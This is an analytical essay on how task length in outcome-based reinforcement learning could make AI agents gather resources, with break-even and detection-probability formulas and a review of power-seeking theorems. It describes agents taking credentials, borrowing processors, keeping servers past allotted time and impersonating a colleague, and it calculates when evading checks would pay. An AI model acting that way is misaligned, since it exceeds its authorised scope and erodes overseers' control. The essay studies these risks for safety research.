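# Agent task horizons and when gathering resources within a training episode starts to pay off

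## Task length, training episodes and resource gathering

An AI agent is a language model that can use tools. It runs commands and reads the results, often for hundreds of steps, without a person directing each one. Developers train agents partly by giving them tasks and rewarding successful attempts, and the tasks that agents can finish get longer every year. AI safety researchers have worried since the 2000s that capable systems would gather computing power, access and other resources that nobody meant them to have. Longer tasks could make this more likely, because gathering resources wastes time in a short task but can raise the score in a long enough one. Training that rewards high scores could then teach agents to do it.

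Gathering resources is more likely to help an agent when its task is long. Consider an agent that can spend an hour getting more computing power before it starts work. If its task is to fix a software bug that takes 20 minutes, the extra hour turns it into an 80-minute job, and the agent probably fails if there is a time limit. If its task is a research question that takes a week, or 168 hours of continuous work, extra processors that shorten the work by only 3% save about five hours, which is more than the hour it took to get them.

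### One reward for a whole attempt

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task and receives a score, called the reward. An update to the model's weights then makes the actions it took more or less likely, depending on the reward. In *outcome-based reinforcement learning*, the reward depends only on the result, such as whether the tests pass or the answer is right. A *training episode* is one attempt, from the first action to the reward.

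In Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used method, the model attempts the same task several times. The trainer computes each attempt's *advantage*, A = (R − μ)/σ, where R is the attempt's reward and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* (2026) describes how, for agents that use tools, every token the model wrote during an attempt receives that attempt's advantage. A positive advantage makes all of those tokens more likely, and a negative one makes them less likely.

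An example with invented figures shows how this affects resource gathering. Suppose that five of ten attempts at the week-long task happen to begin by getting more processors, and that four of those five succeed. Of the five that go straight to work, two succeed. The average reward is 0.6, so (leaving out the division by σ) each success counts +0.4 and each failure −0.6. The total for getting processors first is 4 × 0.4 − 0.6 = +1.0, so the update makes that opening move more likely. Now suppose that in ten attempts at the bug fix, all five direct attempts succeed and only one of the five that go for processors first finishes in time. The average is again 0.6, but the total for going for processors first is 0.4 − 4 × 0.6 = −2.0, so the update makes that move less likely.

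The sum does not include the agent's reason for making the move, so the update strengthens the move equally whether the agent planned it or stumbled on the processors. The move does have to occur in some attempts, because an update cannot strengthen a move the agent never tried.

This kind of credit follows correlation, though, which can mislead in either direction. *When Credit Turns Against Tools* describes training a small open model, Qwen2.5-3B, on mathematics problems with tools available. Accuracy rose, then fell below that of a non-agentic baseline. The paper traces the fall to the credit on tool calls. Failed attempts contained more tool-call text per turn than successful ones, partly because the model tended to call a tool again after an error. Tool calls as a class therefore received negative credit, including the calls that had worked. The same could happen to resource gathering.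 If agents mostly look for more computing power once they are already in trouble, the search will correlate with failure, and training will discourage it even where it helps.

Timing also makes resource gathering harder to learn. Gathering resources is most useful early in an attempt, but a single reward for the whole sequence can be slow to reach the early steps that caused the result, according to the survey *Reinforcement Learning Foundations for Deep Research Systems* (2025). *The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers on long-running agents, likewise describes outcome-only reward as sparser and noisier per step as tasks lengthen. A longer episode therefore increases the potential benefit of acquiring resources early but weakens the signal that would teach the model to do so. Methods that score individual turns or segments restore some of that signal,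 and their effect on resource gathering depends on whether the scorer gives it a high score.

### Why resources serve so many goals

The older argument for expecting AI systems to gather resources was made without reference to training episodes. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), Steve Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them. His example in *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), a conference talk transcript, was a robot whose only goal is to play chess. It would act to prevent being switched off, because it could then play no more chess, and it would try to get more space, time, matter and energy, because almost any goal goes better with more of them. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012).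 The thesis is that some intermediate goals raise the chance of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. Bostrom's list of these goals includes self-preservation, better technology and acquiring resources.

Time matters more in Bostrom's argument for self-preservation and resource acquisition than summaries of it suggest. His case for self-preservation starts from a final goal "that extends some way into the future". He also says that agents may often find it not worthwhile to acquire resources if they can't easily get them or turn them into something useful. Even an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips could keep acquiring resources to recheck its count, he writes, as long as doing so had no relevant downside. Acquiring resources does have a downside in a training episode with a time limit, because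 it uses up time.

*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) retells an example from Alexander Turner and colleagues, in which an agent's first move takes it to one of two rooms or to permanent shutdown. Shutdown leads only to itself, while the rooms lead to further choices, so agents with most goals do better to avoid shutdown. Turner and colleagues conjectured that optimal agents would also tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense when the discount factor γ is close to 1, meaning that the distant future still matters to them. The discount factor is the weight on a reward one step later compared with the same reward now. A reward ten steps away counts for about a thousandth of its value when γ = 0.5 and about nine tenths when γ = 0.99.

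Philosophers dispute how much the thesis predicts. J. Dmitri Gallow, in a draft that applies decision theory to it, concluded that most of Bostrom's list does not follow: if an agent's desires are picked at random, one should not give better than even odds that its choices will promote resource acquisition. One reply is that resources help with later choices, so a model of a single choice leaves out the point in dispute. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) takes a middle position, that the thesis predicts more about agents that could gain absolute or near-absolute power. An agent in a training sandbox cannot gain that much power. It can get a few more processors or a password, and whether either is worth getting depends on what the agent gives up for it, how much it helps and how much time is left.

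The training argument does not depend on how this dispute is resolved. It requires only that acquiring resources raise the score in the episodes sampled during training, whether or not the agent reasons from ends to means. One experiment bears on whether training produces such reasoning. Alparslan, Tanwisuth and Petterson (2026), in *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR*, gave the same 76 prompts to an open model, OLMo-3-7B-Think, at 16 stages of its training, and had another model judge whether each reply contained reasoning in favour of things such as evading shutdown or copying itself. The share of replies that did was 25% before any reinforcement learning, 38% after a stage that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, 46% about 200 steps into outcome-based reinforcement learning, and 12% at the end.

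The peak may be mostly noise, since the neighbouring stages stood at 34% and 38% and a second judge agreed with the first on only 55% of the labels at the peak. The decline at the end looks firmer. But the replies were short texts with no resources at stake, and the training rewarded answers that a program could check, so time spent acquiring resources would probably have earned no reward. We would expect a decline if payoff drives the learning, but also if outcome-based training never teaches resource gathering at any task length, and this experiment cannot distinguish the two explanations.

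### Four lengths

Discussions of "long" tasks run together four quantities that can move independently.

| Length | What it is | Usual unit |
|---|---|---|
| Task horizon | The length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, 50% unless another is given | Hours of skilled human work |
| Run length | How long an agent actually works on a task | Steps, tokens or clock time |
| Training episode | One attempt in reinforcement learning, from first action to reward | Steps, tokens or clock time |
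| Deployment | The period for which an agent works for its users, over any number of tasks | Days to months |

METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, uses "task horizon" for the length of tasks a model can do, measured by how long they take humans. An agent may therefore finish an eight-hour task in one hour or in twenty. Chen and colleagues call METR's measure "autonomy time" and use "horizon" for the number of steps a task requires.

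Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, count tool calls, tokens, clock time and changes to outside systems among the components of run length. They note that repeated failures can stretch a twenty-operation task to eighty, so a long run may reflect failures rather than an ambitious task. Run length also depends on the *harness*, the software around the model that runs its tools, stores its notes and restarts it after errors. Chen and colleagues observe that the same model completes measurably longer tasks in a better harness.

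The training episode determines what training can reward. A developer might train an agent on one-hour episodes and then deploy it for a month. That training would not reward the agent for gathering a resource that becomes useful only after a day. The agent might still gather it in deployment, either because it reasons that doing so would help or because it learned a habit from gathering resources that were easier to get and became useful within the hour. The episode a developer defines may also differ from what the philosopher Joe Carlsmith calls the *incentivized episode*, the span of consequences that training actually rewards or punishes the model for. If one attempt leaves files on a shared disk and a later attempt benefits from them, the incentivized episode may extend beyond the one the developer defined.

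### Benign accumulation and acquisitive behaviour

*Within-episode accumulation* is spending early effort on tools, information, computing power, access or position that helps later in the same episode. Most of it is ordinary good work, such as writing a test suite before changing a program or keeping notes on which experiments have failed. Accumulation is *benign* while it stays within what the task's owner provided or would approve. *Acquisitive behaviour* is taking or holding resources, access or position beyond what the owner assigned. For example, an agent might find another team's password in a configuration file and use it to run jobs on that team's processors, or start a hidden background process to keep its hold on a server after its allotted time.

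A scheme from Wang and colleagues shows why the same reward could teach both authorised and unauthorised resource gathering. They describe a task by the outcome it must reach, the conditions that must hold throughout, the set of authorised actions and the budget. A run *completes* the task if the final state meets the outcome condition. It does so in a *policy-compliant* way only if every action was also authorised and the conditions held. A reward that depends only on the outcome measures completion, so notes and borrowed processors that save the same two hours bring the same gain, and the update strengthens whichever of them the successful attempts contained. Developers do penalise unauthorised actions, but the penalty applies only to those that a check detects, and a week-long run contains far more actions to check than a 20-minute one.

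Permission, then, separates the two kinds, though it can be hard to tell whether an agent has it. Asking for a larger server through the proper form is benign if the owner would grant it. An agent can also exceed a task's scope without acquiring anything. Wang and colleagues describe an agent, logged into a company chat as an administrator, that had to get a repository's location from a colleague called Alex Turner. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and then spent 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. The agent used its access without authorisation, but it accumulated and gained nothing. *Instrumental Choices* (2026), a benchmark that places agents in file systems stocked with tools, policies and logs, gives the same label to behaviours that fit the convergence thesis and to shortcuts that may not strictly fit it. A high rate on such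 a test may therefore reflect corner-cutting that would help in a short task as well as in a long one.

### A testable question

Any particular acquisition should have a *break-even length*, the shortest episode in which it raises the expected score. That length depends on what the task rewards. A *fixed deliverable*, such as the bug fix, has a definite finished state, after which more resources add nothing to the score. With an *open-ended objective*, such as the speed of a program or the profit of a shop, more or better work can always raise the score. The break-even length also depends on how reliable the agent is, because an agent that breaks down on the third day never benefits from the work it put into gathering resources on the first. The *hazard rate* is the chance of a fatal error per unit of work, and the *half-life* is the amount of work after which half of all attempts have failed.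 A steady hazard rate of 7% per hour gives a half-life of a little under ten hours.

An experiment could settle much of this by training copies of one model on the same kind of task, with the same resources available and the same rules about them, and varying only the length of the training episode. If the argument from payoff is right, acquisitive behaviour should be rare in copies trained on episodes shorter than the calculated break-even length and more common in copies trained on longer ones, with the change occurring somewhere near that length. If only benign accumulation increases, the copies have learned that gathering resources is worthwhile but still follow the rules. Less direct evidence comes from calculations of when an acquisition is worthwhile, measurements of task horizons, and developers' statements about how long they train and run their agents. It also comes from experiments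 in simulated businesses and on research tasks with limited computing power, observation of ordinary long runs, and reports of incidents in which agents took resources nobody had assigned to them. Studies of human managers are relevant too, because managers also choose between doing the work and building the means to do more of it.

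## Calculations: how long a task must be before gathering resources pays

A few lines of algebra give the break-even length of an acquisition, if one knows what it costs and how much it helps. Suppose an agent has T hours, and its score is the amount of work it gets done. It works at a steady rate of one unit per hour, so if it starts straight away it finishes T units. Alternatively, it spends the first c hours acquiring something that raises its rate by a fraction g, and then works for T − c hours at a rate of 1 + g. The acquisition pays when

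(T − c)(1 + g) > T, which is the same as T > c(1 + g)/g.

Suppose gathering resources takes c = 30 minutes and raises the agent's work rate by g = 25%, from 1 unit an hour to 1.25. The break-even length is 0.5 × 1.25/0.25 = 2.5 hours. An agent with exactly 2.5 hours spends half an hour gathering and then works for two hours at the higher rate, producing 2.5 units, the same as it would have without gathering. With two hours it produces 1.875 units instead of 2, and with eight hours 9.375 instead of 8. The formula also covers a task with a fixed amount of work that would take T hours at the old rate, but there the benefit is finishing early, which may or may not be rewarded.

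The threshold also equals c + c/g. The agent needs c hours to get the resource and then c/g hours of faster work to make up the lost time. Carlsmith similarly separates getting power from using it. He lists an adequate time horizon among the preconditions for an AI system to seek power, meaning that the consequences it cares about must be far enough away for it to do both. His time horizon is different from METR's task horizon. In his example, a coding task is due in ten minutes, and hacking into extra computing power might help in principle but there may be no time for it. If g is 25%, the hack would have to take less than two minutes to save time.

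Carlsmith's earlier essay, *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, treats this precondition as a weak point in the classic arguments for AI risk. Those arguments often assume a system that cares about the whole future, but building systems to make money over the next year does not produce one. However, he is discussing world takeover, for which c is enormous. For a password in a configuration file, c is a few minutes, so the precondition is far easier to meet. The values in this table are invented and only illustrate the spread.

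| Acquisition | Time to get it (c) | Increase in rate (g) | Break-even length |
|---|---|---|---|
| A password that saves waiting for approvals | 3 minutes | 5% | 1 hour 3 minutes |
| Twice as many processors | 1 hour | 25% | 5 hours |
| A reusable tool for a step that recurs | 4 hours | 10% | 44 hours |

The password helps least but breaks even soonest, because it takes almost no time to get. If real acquisition times are anything like these, only quick acquisitions are worthwhile in short tasks, and picking up a stray credential is quicker than building a good tool.

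The 25% figure for the processors assumes that the agent spends 40% of its time waiting for computations. Doubling the processors halves the waiting, so ten hours of work takes eight. Unlimited processors would cut it to six, but if acquiring them took an hour, the run would still have to last 2.5 hours to break even. An agent that spends nearly all its time reading and writing text would gain very little from extra processors.

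An acquisition of this kind gains the most at the start of a run, since each hour of delay loses g hours' worth of work. Later in the run, the gain depends on the time left. An agent halfway through a five-hour run has 2.5 hours remaining, so the 30-minute acquisition no longer gains it anything.

### Asking, taking and buying time

Waiting for resources slows an agent less than working to get them, because it can continue the task while it waits. Suppose an agent can take some processors without permission in 5 minutes, or spend 5 minutes on a request form and receive them two hours later. With g = 25%, taking them breaks even on a 25-minute task, and requesting them breaks even on a task of 2 hours 25 minutes. Between those lengths, only taking them without permission increases output. On longer tasks both routes do, but taking them yields an extra half-hour's work, the 25% that the agent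 would have gained during the two-hour wait. On a 40-hour task that is about 1% of the output, so a 1% risk of losing the whole score would cancel it. Longer tasks therefore make processors more worth having, but they also make the delay from asking permission matter less, at least where the owner would say yes.

Some acquisitions do not raise the rate. For example, an agent can gain hours by keeping a server running past its allotted time. If it spends c hours to arrange d extra hours, it gains time whenever d is greater than c, regardless of T. Finding the answer key also saves time in any task that takes longer than the search. The argument from task length applies to resources that take time to make up for the hours spent getting them, and a good deal of misbehaviour does not involve such resources.

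### The chance of getting caught

Suppose a check catches the acquisition with probability p and sets the score to zero. The expected score is then (1 − p)(T − c)(1 + g). Writing m for (1 − p)(1 + g), the condition becomes T > cm/(m − 1). With c = 30 minutes, g = 25% and p = 10%, m is 1.125 and the break-even length rises from 2.5 hours to 4.5. At p = 15% it is 8.5 hours, and at 19% it is 40.5. At 20%, m is exactly 1 and no run is long enough. Once p reaches g/(1 + g), acquiring resources is not worthwhile at any run length, because the possible loss grows along with the gain. On a 100-hour run, a zero loses 100 hours' work, while the faster rate adds at most 25 hours' worth.

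This limit is lowest for the acquisitions that break even soonest. For the password in the table, with g = 5%, the limit is 4.8%, so a check that caught one attempt in twenty would deter acquiring the password at every task length. Deterring acquisition of the processors would take a check that catches one attempt in five.

If the search for processors succeeds only half the time and otherwise wastes 30 minutes, the average gain in rate is 12.5%, and the break-even length is again 4.5 hours. A 50% chance of gaining nothing therefore raises the break-even length as much as a 10% chance of losing everything. As long as the search has some chance of success, it pays off on a long enough task.

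A fixed penalty also raises the task length at which gathering resources becomes worthwhile, but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a check catches p = 10% of attempts and deducts F = 10 hours' worth of work, leaving the rest of the score alone. The condition is then T > [c(1 + g) + pF]/g, which gives a threshold of 6.5 hours. A check that caught every attempt would raise the threshold to 42.5 hours, so gathering resources would still be worthwhile on a week-long run.

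Whether a real penalty is fixed in this sense depends on how the developer scales the scores. If a 100-hour run earns a hundred times as much as a one-hour run, a constant deduction matters less as tasks lengthen. If the developer scales scores so that direct work always earns 1, a deduction of 0.5 removes half the score for direct work at any length and behaves like the zero score. With g = 25%, this deduction would deter gathering resources at every length once the check caught half the attempts.

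Holding p constant across run lengths is probably also wrong, because a longer run gives people more time to notice the borrowed processors. Suppose the risk of discovery is 2% for each hour of use, and discovery means a score of zero. The 30-minute acquisition raises the expected score only in runs between about 3.2 and 8.7 hours long. In shorter runs the agent does not make up the half hour, and in longer ones the risk of discovery outweighs the gain from the extra processors.

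Carlsmith's account also includes inhibition, his term for how much a system dislikes what it would have to do along the way. His example is an employee who could steal $10 million from her company but would have to lie to do it. Training may similarly give a model a dislike of using other people's credentials. If that dislike acts as a fixed penalty, a long enough run will outweigh it, but if it acts as a flat rule, the length of the run makes no difference. Whether safety training produces a fixed penalty or a flat rule is an empirical question.

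### Resources that compound

Some resources help an agent get more of them. For example, an agent that earns money can rent processors and use them to earn more. Suppose an agent starts with the capacity to do one unit of work per hour, and its score is its total output. Its capacity grows exponentially at a rate r while it reinvests everything and stays constant while it works. If it reinvests for the first s hours of a T-hour task and then works until the end, it produces e^(rs) × (T − s) units.

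To find the best s, consider an agent deciding whether to reinvest for one more minute. It would give up a minute's output at its present capacity, but raise that capacity by a fraction r/60 for the rest of the run. With h hours left, it would gain rh minutes' output, so reinvesting is worthwhile when rh is greater than 1, meaning more than 1/r hours remain. The agent should therefore reinvest everything until 1/r hours before the end, then only work. If T is less than 1/r, it should never reinvest. Splitting its effort does not help, because at any moment one use of the next minute is worth more than the other.

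The best plan produces e^(rT−1)/r, while an agent that never reinvests produces T, a ratio of e^(rT−1)/(rT). This ratio is 1 when rT = 1, 1.36 when rT = 2 and 2.46 when rT = 3. If resources grow at 5% an hour, doubling about every 14 hours, reinvesting raises output only on tasks longer than 20 hours. An agent with 60 hours would reinvest for 40, reach 7.4 times its original capacity, and produce 148 units instead of 60.

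If getting caught means a zero score, a high enough chance of detection p deters at any task length in the one-off case, because the gain can never exceed g. With growth, the gain has no ceiling, so for any p below 100% some run is long enough to make the risk worthwhile. The p needed to deter is 1 − 1/gain, which is 26% when rT = 2, 59% when rT = 3 and 91% when rT = 5.

Growth like this can't last long, especially in a sandbox, which may have a fixed pool of processors. If the pool is eight times what the agent started with, the ceiling starts to matter at about rT = 3.1, and beyond that point the agent should reinvest only until it reaches the ceiling. At rT = 10, the gain is 6.3 times with the ceiling and 810 times without it. Developers are unlikely to build an environment that allows the larger gain, though one where the agent trades with real customers would come closer than one where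 it fixes bugs.

The threshold also depends on scoring the agent by its total output. If the score instead counts everything the agent holds at the end, including capacity, reinvesting is worthwhile from the first step in a run of any length, because the agent never has to stop and convert its holdings into work. If only cash counts, the agent has to stop buying in time to sell. Scoring an agent on final net worth makes accumulation the task, so accumulation in a short run is not evidence about the effect of task length.

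### A sharp threshold and a gradual gain

As tasks lengthen, the best policy changes abruptly at the break-even length, but the gain from following it grows gradually from zero. Below that length the agent should not acquire resources at all, and above it, in the one-off case, it should acquire them immediately. This table gives the best policy's score divided by the score of an agent that only works, in the one-off case with c = 30 minutes and g = 25%.

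| Run length, as a multiple of the break-even length | One-off acquisition | Compounding resources |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| 1.1 | 1.023 | 1.005 |
| 1.5 | 1.083 | 1.099 |
| 2 | 1.125 | 1.359 |
| 3 | 1.167 | 2.463 |
| 5 | 1.200 | 10.92 |

The one-off gain rises steadily, then levels off towards 1.25. The compounding gain is almost flat at first and then grows faster and faster, so the advantage of reinvesting would be barely noticeable in runs slightly past the threshold and very large in runs three times as long.

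Training has to detect this gain despite noise in the scores. Suppose that scores on a task vary from attempt to attempt with a standard deviation of 30% of the average, an invented but not unreasonable figure. At 1.1 times the break-even length, it would take about 33,000 attempts of each kind for the difference between reinvesting and not reinvesting to be twice its standard error. At 1.5 times, it would take about 73. Reinforcement learning doesn't require a statistically significant difference, since a weak push repeated over many updates can still shift a model. But we expect the behaviour to appear some way past the calculated break-even length, by an amount that depends on how much training the model gets.

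A mix of tasks smooths the onset further, because tasks differ in the resources they offer and the effort needed to acquire them. If break-even lengths were spread evenly on a logarithmic scale between 1 hour and 100 hours, acquisition would be worthwhile in about a quarter of three-hour runs, half of ten-hour runs and three quarters of thirty-hour runs. A plot of the behaviour's frequency against run length would rise smoothly, even though each task had a sharp threshold.

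The model may also learn one habit for all its tasks if it cannot tell how long each will be. Suppose some tasks last one hour and the others ten, and the 30-minute acquisition is available in all of them. Always acquiring lowers the score by 37.5% in the short tasks and raises it by 18.75% in the long ones. If every task carries equal weight, the habit raises the average score only when more than two thirds of the tasks are long. If the reward is total output, so that a ten-hour task counts ten times as much, more than one in six is enough. An agent that knows its deadline can acquire in the long tasks only. Telling an agent its time limit, which seems harmless, therefore makes this conditional behaviour easier to learn.

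### What the power-seeking theorems add

The best-known formal results on power-seeking use a discount factor γ to represent patience and have no deadline, but a high γ has much the same effect as a long episode. For example, if each step lasts one minute, acquiring resources uses up 30 steps and multiplies the reward per step by 1.25, and work goes on forever, then acquiring is worthwhile when γ^30 × 1.25 > 1, which means γ > 0.9926. At that threshold, the weights on all future steps add up to about 135, so the agent is in much the same position as one with a deadline of 2.25 hours. The break-even deadline without discounting is 2.5 hours.

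The two rooms and the shutdown state that the opening section described come from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability, over many possible reward functions, to collect reward from there onwards:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here V* is the best discounted total the agent can reach from state s, R(s) is the reward for the state it is in, and E is the average over reward functions. The factor in front keeps the quantity from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. When rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 0.5 and the right-hand room 0.67, whatever γ is. The left-hand room has a state in which the agent cannot stay, so it can collect that state's reward only every other step. The room's power falls from 0.67 when γ is near 0 to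 0.58 when γ = 1. An agent that looks only one step ahead therefore has no reason to prefer either room, but the right-hand room's advantage grows as γ rises.

Turner and colleagues prove two kinds of result. The first is that, at every discount factor γ, a move that keeps more options open tends to be optimal, meaning that this holds for at least half of the ways of shuffling the same rewards among the states. This requires one part of the environment to contain an exact copy of the other, a condition they describe as hard to satisfy. The second result applies more widely, but only to agents that maximise average reward over unlimited time, the limit where γ = 1. Such agents tend to end up wherever the larger set of possible final situations lies, and so tend to avoid shutdown. Because power changes continuously with γ, a move that gains power at γ = 1 also gains it at values close enough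 to 1. The proof does not give a number for how close, and they leave it to future work to show that such moves are also optimal there. They extrapolate their conjecture about accumulating resources from these theorems and do not prove it.

For training episodes that end, the theorems show the direction of the effect but not how long an episode must be for gathering resources to be worthwhile. An infinitely patient agent has an infinitely long run, in which nearly any acquisition with a positive g is worthwhile by the sums above. A developer needs to know whether the same acquisition is worthwhile within eight hours.

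Turner and colleagues also show that moving to a state with more power can be the wrong choice for most goals. In one small environment, moving north leads to a state with a power of 0.75 and moving north-east to one with a power of 0.67, yet north-east is optimal for two thirds of random reward functions. An agent with T hours would likewise do worse by stopping to collect processors it will hardly use.

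Another of their examples concerns agents that, like all trained models, are not optimal. In one state, half the available actions lead to one outcome and half to another. In a second state, three outcomes are possible, but two of them each require one exact action out of an astronomically large number. An optimal agent has more power in the second state, but a real learner has more in the first because it will never find those two actions. Training has the same limit with resource acquisitions that the model never tries. Turner and Tadepalli (2022) consider decision-makers ranging from optimal to random, including ones that learn from their environment. They find that many are "retargetable", meaning roughly that changing their objective redirects their choices.

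Two other formal treatments come closer to an episode with an end. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* uses finite decision trees with no discounting, and the agent cares only about the final outcome. Its author, Christian Tarsney, shows that an agent's options cannot always be ranked by power. The one-off acquisition is a simple case where they can, and the ranking depends on the length of the run. In a run shorter than the break-even length, acquiring resources reduces the agent's power, because an agent that starts work immediately can reach every level of output that an acquiring agent can, and higher ones too. In a longer run, acquiring increases the agent's power because it widens the range of output the agent can reach. If the processors speed up only some kinds of work, each plan can reach outcomes that the other cannot, so the two plans can't be ranked by power.

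The other is an older model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares, which *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024) describes in detail. It divides the world into regions and runs for a fixed number of steps without discounting. The agent spends resources in each region, and some spending yields new resources for the next step, much as reinvestment does in the compounding model. The central idea is a "cheap lunch", a plan that returns at least what the agent put into a region and sometimes more. An agent that is indifferent to a region loses nothing by taking a cheap lunch there. If the proceeds would raise its score elsewhere, every best plan involves taking resources from that region. An agent that cares about the region up to some limit will still take them if the gain elsewhere exceeds that limit. Whether a plan is a cheap lunch depends on the resources it uses and the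 steps remaining, so the break-even formula applies here.

### Thorstad's objections

Thorstad's main objection to both sets of theorems is that they establish the wrong claim. The argument that power-seeking AI threatens humanity needs what he calls Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the claim that many kinds of agent would be likely to seek power to a degree that would permanently disempower humanity. Turner and colleagues prove results about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, then reach resource accumulation by a conjecture, with little argument for that step. This criticism is fair, and the gap between keeping options open and accumulating resources matters for training episodes too, because accumulation is what is in question there. But the argument from payoff in training does not need the catastrophic claim.

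The more recent *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* argues against the method of counting reward functions. It replaces the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, called Dreamland, where the agent can wander about counting sheep but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, the theorem implies that going there tends to be optimal. If we accept this, the danger has an easy fix. If we object that the agent would see that all the sheep-counting states are much the same, then the number of states an agent could reach was never a good guide to what it would do. It is hard to see how anyone who predicts behaviour from the count alone could avoid both conclusions.

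He makes the same point about shuffled rewards. An agent that values shutdown at 3 and everything else at 2 or less will shut itself down. Most ways of shuffling those values would make it avoid shutdown, but the agent acts on the values it has. The shuffled values matter only if training could easily have produced them, and he argues that it probably could not for a system able to learn values from reasonably good training.

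This objection doesn't apply to the break-even sums, which involve no counting and only test whether an acquisition raises the score that the developer actually uses. But another of his distinctions still applies, between what would help an agent reach its goals and what the agent will pursue. He remarks that money would help him with many of his own goals, yet he would not rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it. A positive g in a long run shows only that the acquisition would help. Outcome-based reinforcement learning is a reason to expect that what helps will also become more frequent, and a stronger reason than anything in the theorems. Much still depends, however, on what else training has taught the model about other people's property.

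Thorstad also faults the theorems for assuming almost nothing about the people who design the systems. In the model by Benson-Tilsen and Soares, the designers could give a heavy weight to the region where humans live, and resources would then flow into it. In training episodes, the developer similarly chooses most of the quantities in the formulas. T is the length of the episode, p depends on how closely somebody checks the runs, and c and g depend on what the developer leaves in the sandbox.

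## Calculations for an agent that makes mistakes

The calculations so far assume an agent that works steadily until its time runs out. Real agents can fail before they benefit from the resources they gathered. Depending on how the developer scores the task, this risk can reduce the expected benefit of gathering resources early.

### A half-life for agents

The simplest model of an unreliable agent assumes a constant hazard rate, meaning the same chance of a fatal error in every unit of work. Ord (2025) argued in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* that this model fits METR's results about as well as the more complicated curve METR uses. If the hazard is constant, METR's 50% horizon is the agent's half-life. An agent with a one-hour half-life completes half of one-hour tasks, a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour tasks. Ord reasoned that a long task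 is a chain of subtasks, all of which the agent must get right. He took the fit as indirect evidence that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes, but he claimed only that the pattern was roughly true and had not tested it formally.

Ord's half-life, like METR's horizon, is measured in human time, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The time an acquisition takes, c, must therefore also be in human time when we compare it with a half-life. An agent can expect to make far fewer mistakes in an hour of waiting for a reply than in an hour of trying to get into an unfamiliar server.

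### When output counts until the first fatal error

Suppose the score is the amount of work an agent completes before its first fatal error, and there is no deadline. An agent with half-life H that spends c hours on an acquisition survives those hours with probability 2^(−c/H), and from then on it can expect 1 + g times as much output as before. The acquisition pays when

2^(−c/H) × (1 + g) > 1, which is the same as c < H × log₂(1 + g).

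Unlike in the error-free case, c has a ceiling however long the run is. At g = 25%, the ceiling is about 0.32 of the half-life. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gave Claude Opus 4.5 a 50% horizon of 320 minutes, which puts the ceiling at 1.7 hours. For Claude Opus 4.6, with a horizon of about 12 hours, the ceiling is 3.9 hours. For an agent with a half-life of one hour, it is 19 minutes.

With a deadline T, the condition becomes 2^(−T/H) < [(1 + g) × 2^(−c/H) − 1]/g. The table applies this condition to the invented acquisitions from the previous section.

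| Acquisition | Break-even, no errors | Half-life 1 hour | Half-life 320 minutes | Half-life 12 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password (3 minutes, g = 5%) | 1 h 3 min | 1 h 49 min | 1 h 7 min | 1 h 5 min |
| Some processors (30 minutes, g = 25%) | 2.5 h | never | 2.9 h | 2.7 h |
| Twice the processors (1 hour, g = 25%) | 5 h | never | 7.2 h | 5.7 h |
| Reusable tool (4 hours, g = 10%) | 44 h | never | never | never |

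Accounting for mistakes greatly reduces the value of slow projects but barely affects quick ones. An agent with a half-life under 29 hours never gains from building the reusable tool, however long the run, but even an agent with a one-hour half-life should pick up the password if it has two hours to work. Unreliability therefore discourages slow, mostly benign accumulation much more than it discourages taking a stray credential.

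Similarly, when resources compound, reinvesting can be worthwhile only if the agent's half-life exceeds the resources' doubling time. In the earlier example, resources grow at 5% an hour and double in about 14 hours. An agent with a half-life of 12 hours has a 5.6% chance of breaking down each hour, which is higher than the growth rate, so it should never reinvest, however long the run. With a half-life of 24 hours, reinvesting is worthwhile when at least about 30 hours remain, compared with 20 for an agent that makes no mistakes.

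These calculations assume that fatal errors occur at a certain rate per hour, whereas Ord's hazard depends on the amount of work done. Under Ord's hazard, an agent that uses processors to get through the same steps faster also reaches its next mistake sooner. With no deadline, it completes the same expected amount of work before that mistake with or without the processors, and the half hour spent getting them only adds risk. The processors therefore help only when time is limited. With a half-life of 320 minutes, the 30-minute acquisition raises expected output in runs of between about 3.9 and 12.7 hours, and lowers it in shorter or longer runs. A tool that removes steps from the job also removes chances to go wrong, so the ceiling formula applies to it unchanged.

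### When the agent must finish a fixed amount of work

Many training tasks pay nothing for partial work. The reward is 1 if the tests pass at the end and 0 if they don't. Suppose the job takes W hours, and any fatal error along the way fails it. An agent that starts straight away passes with probability 2^(−W/H). An agent that makes the acquisition first is exposed for c + W/(1 + g) hours, so it passes with probability 2^(−(c + W/(1 + g))/H). The second probability is larger whenever

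c + W/(1 + g) < W, which is the same as W > c(1 + g)/g.

This is the same break-even formula as for an agent that never errs, and it does not contain H. With c = 30 minutes and g = 25%, the threshold is 2.5 hours however reliable the agent is. Unreliability is not a reason to discount early investment here, because either plan succeeds only if the agent avoids a fatal error until the end, and the shorter plan gives it less time to make one.

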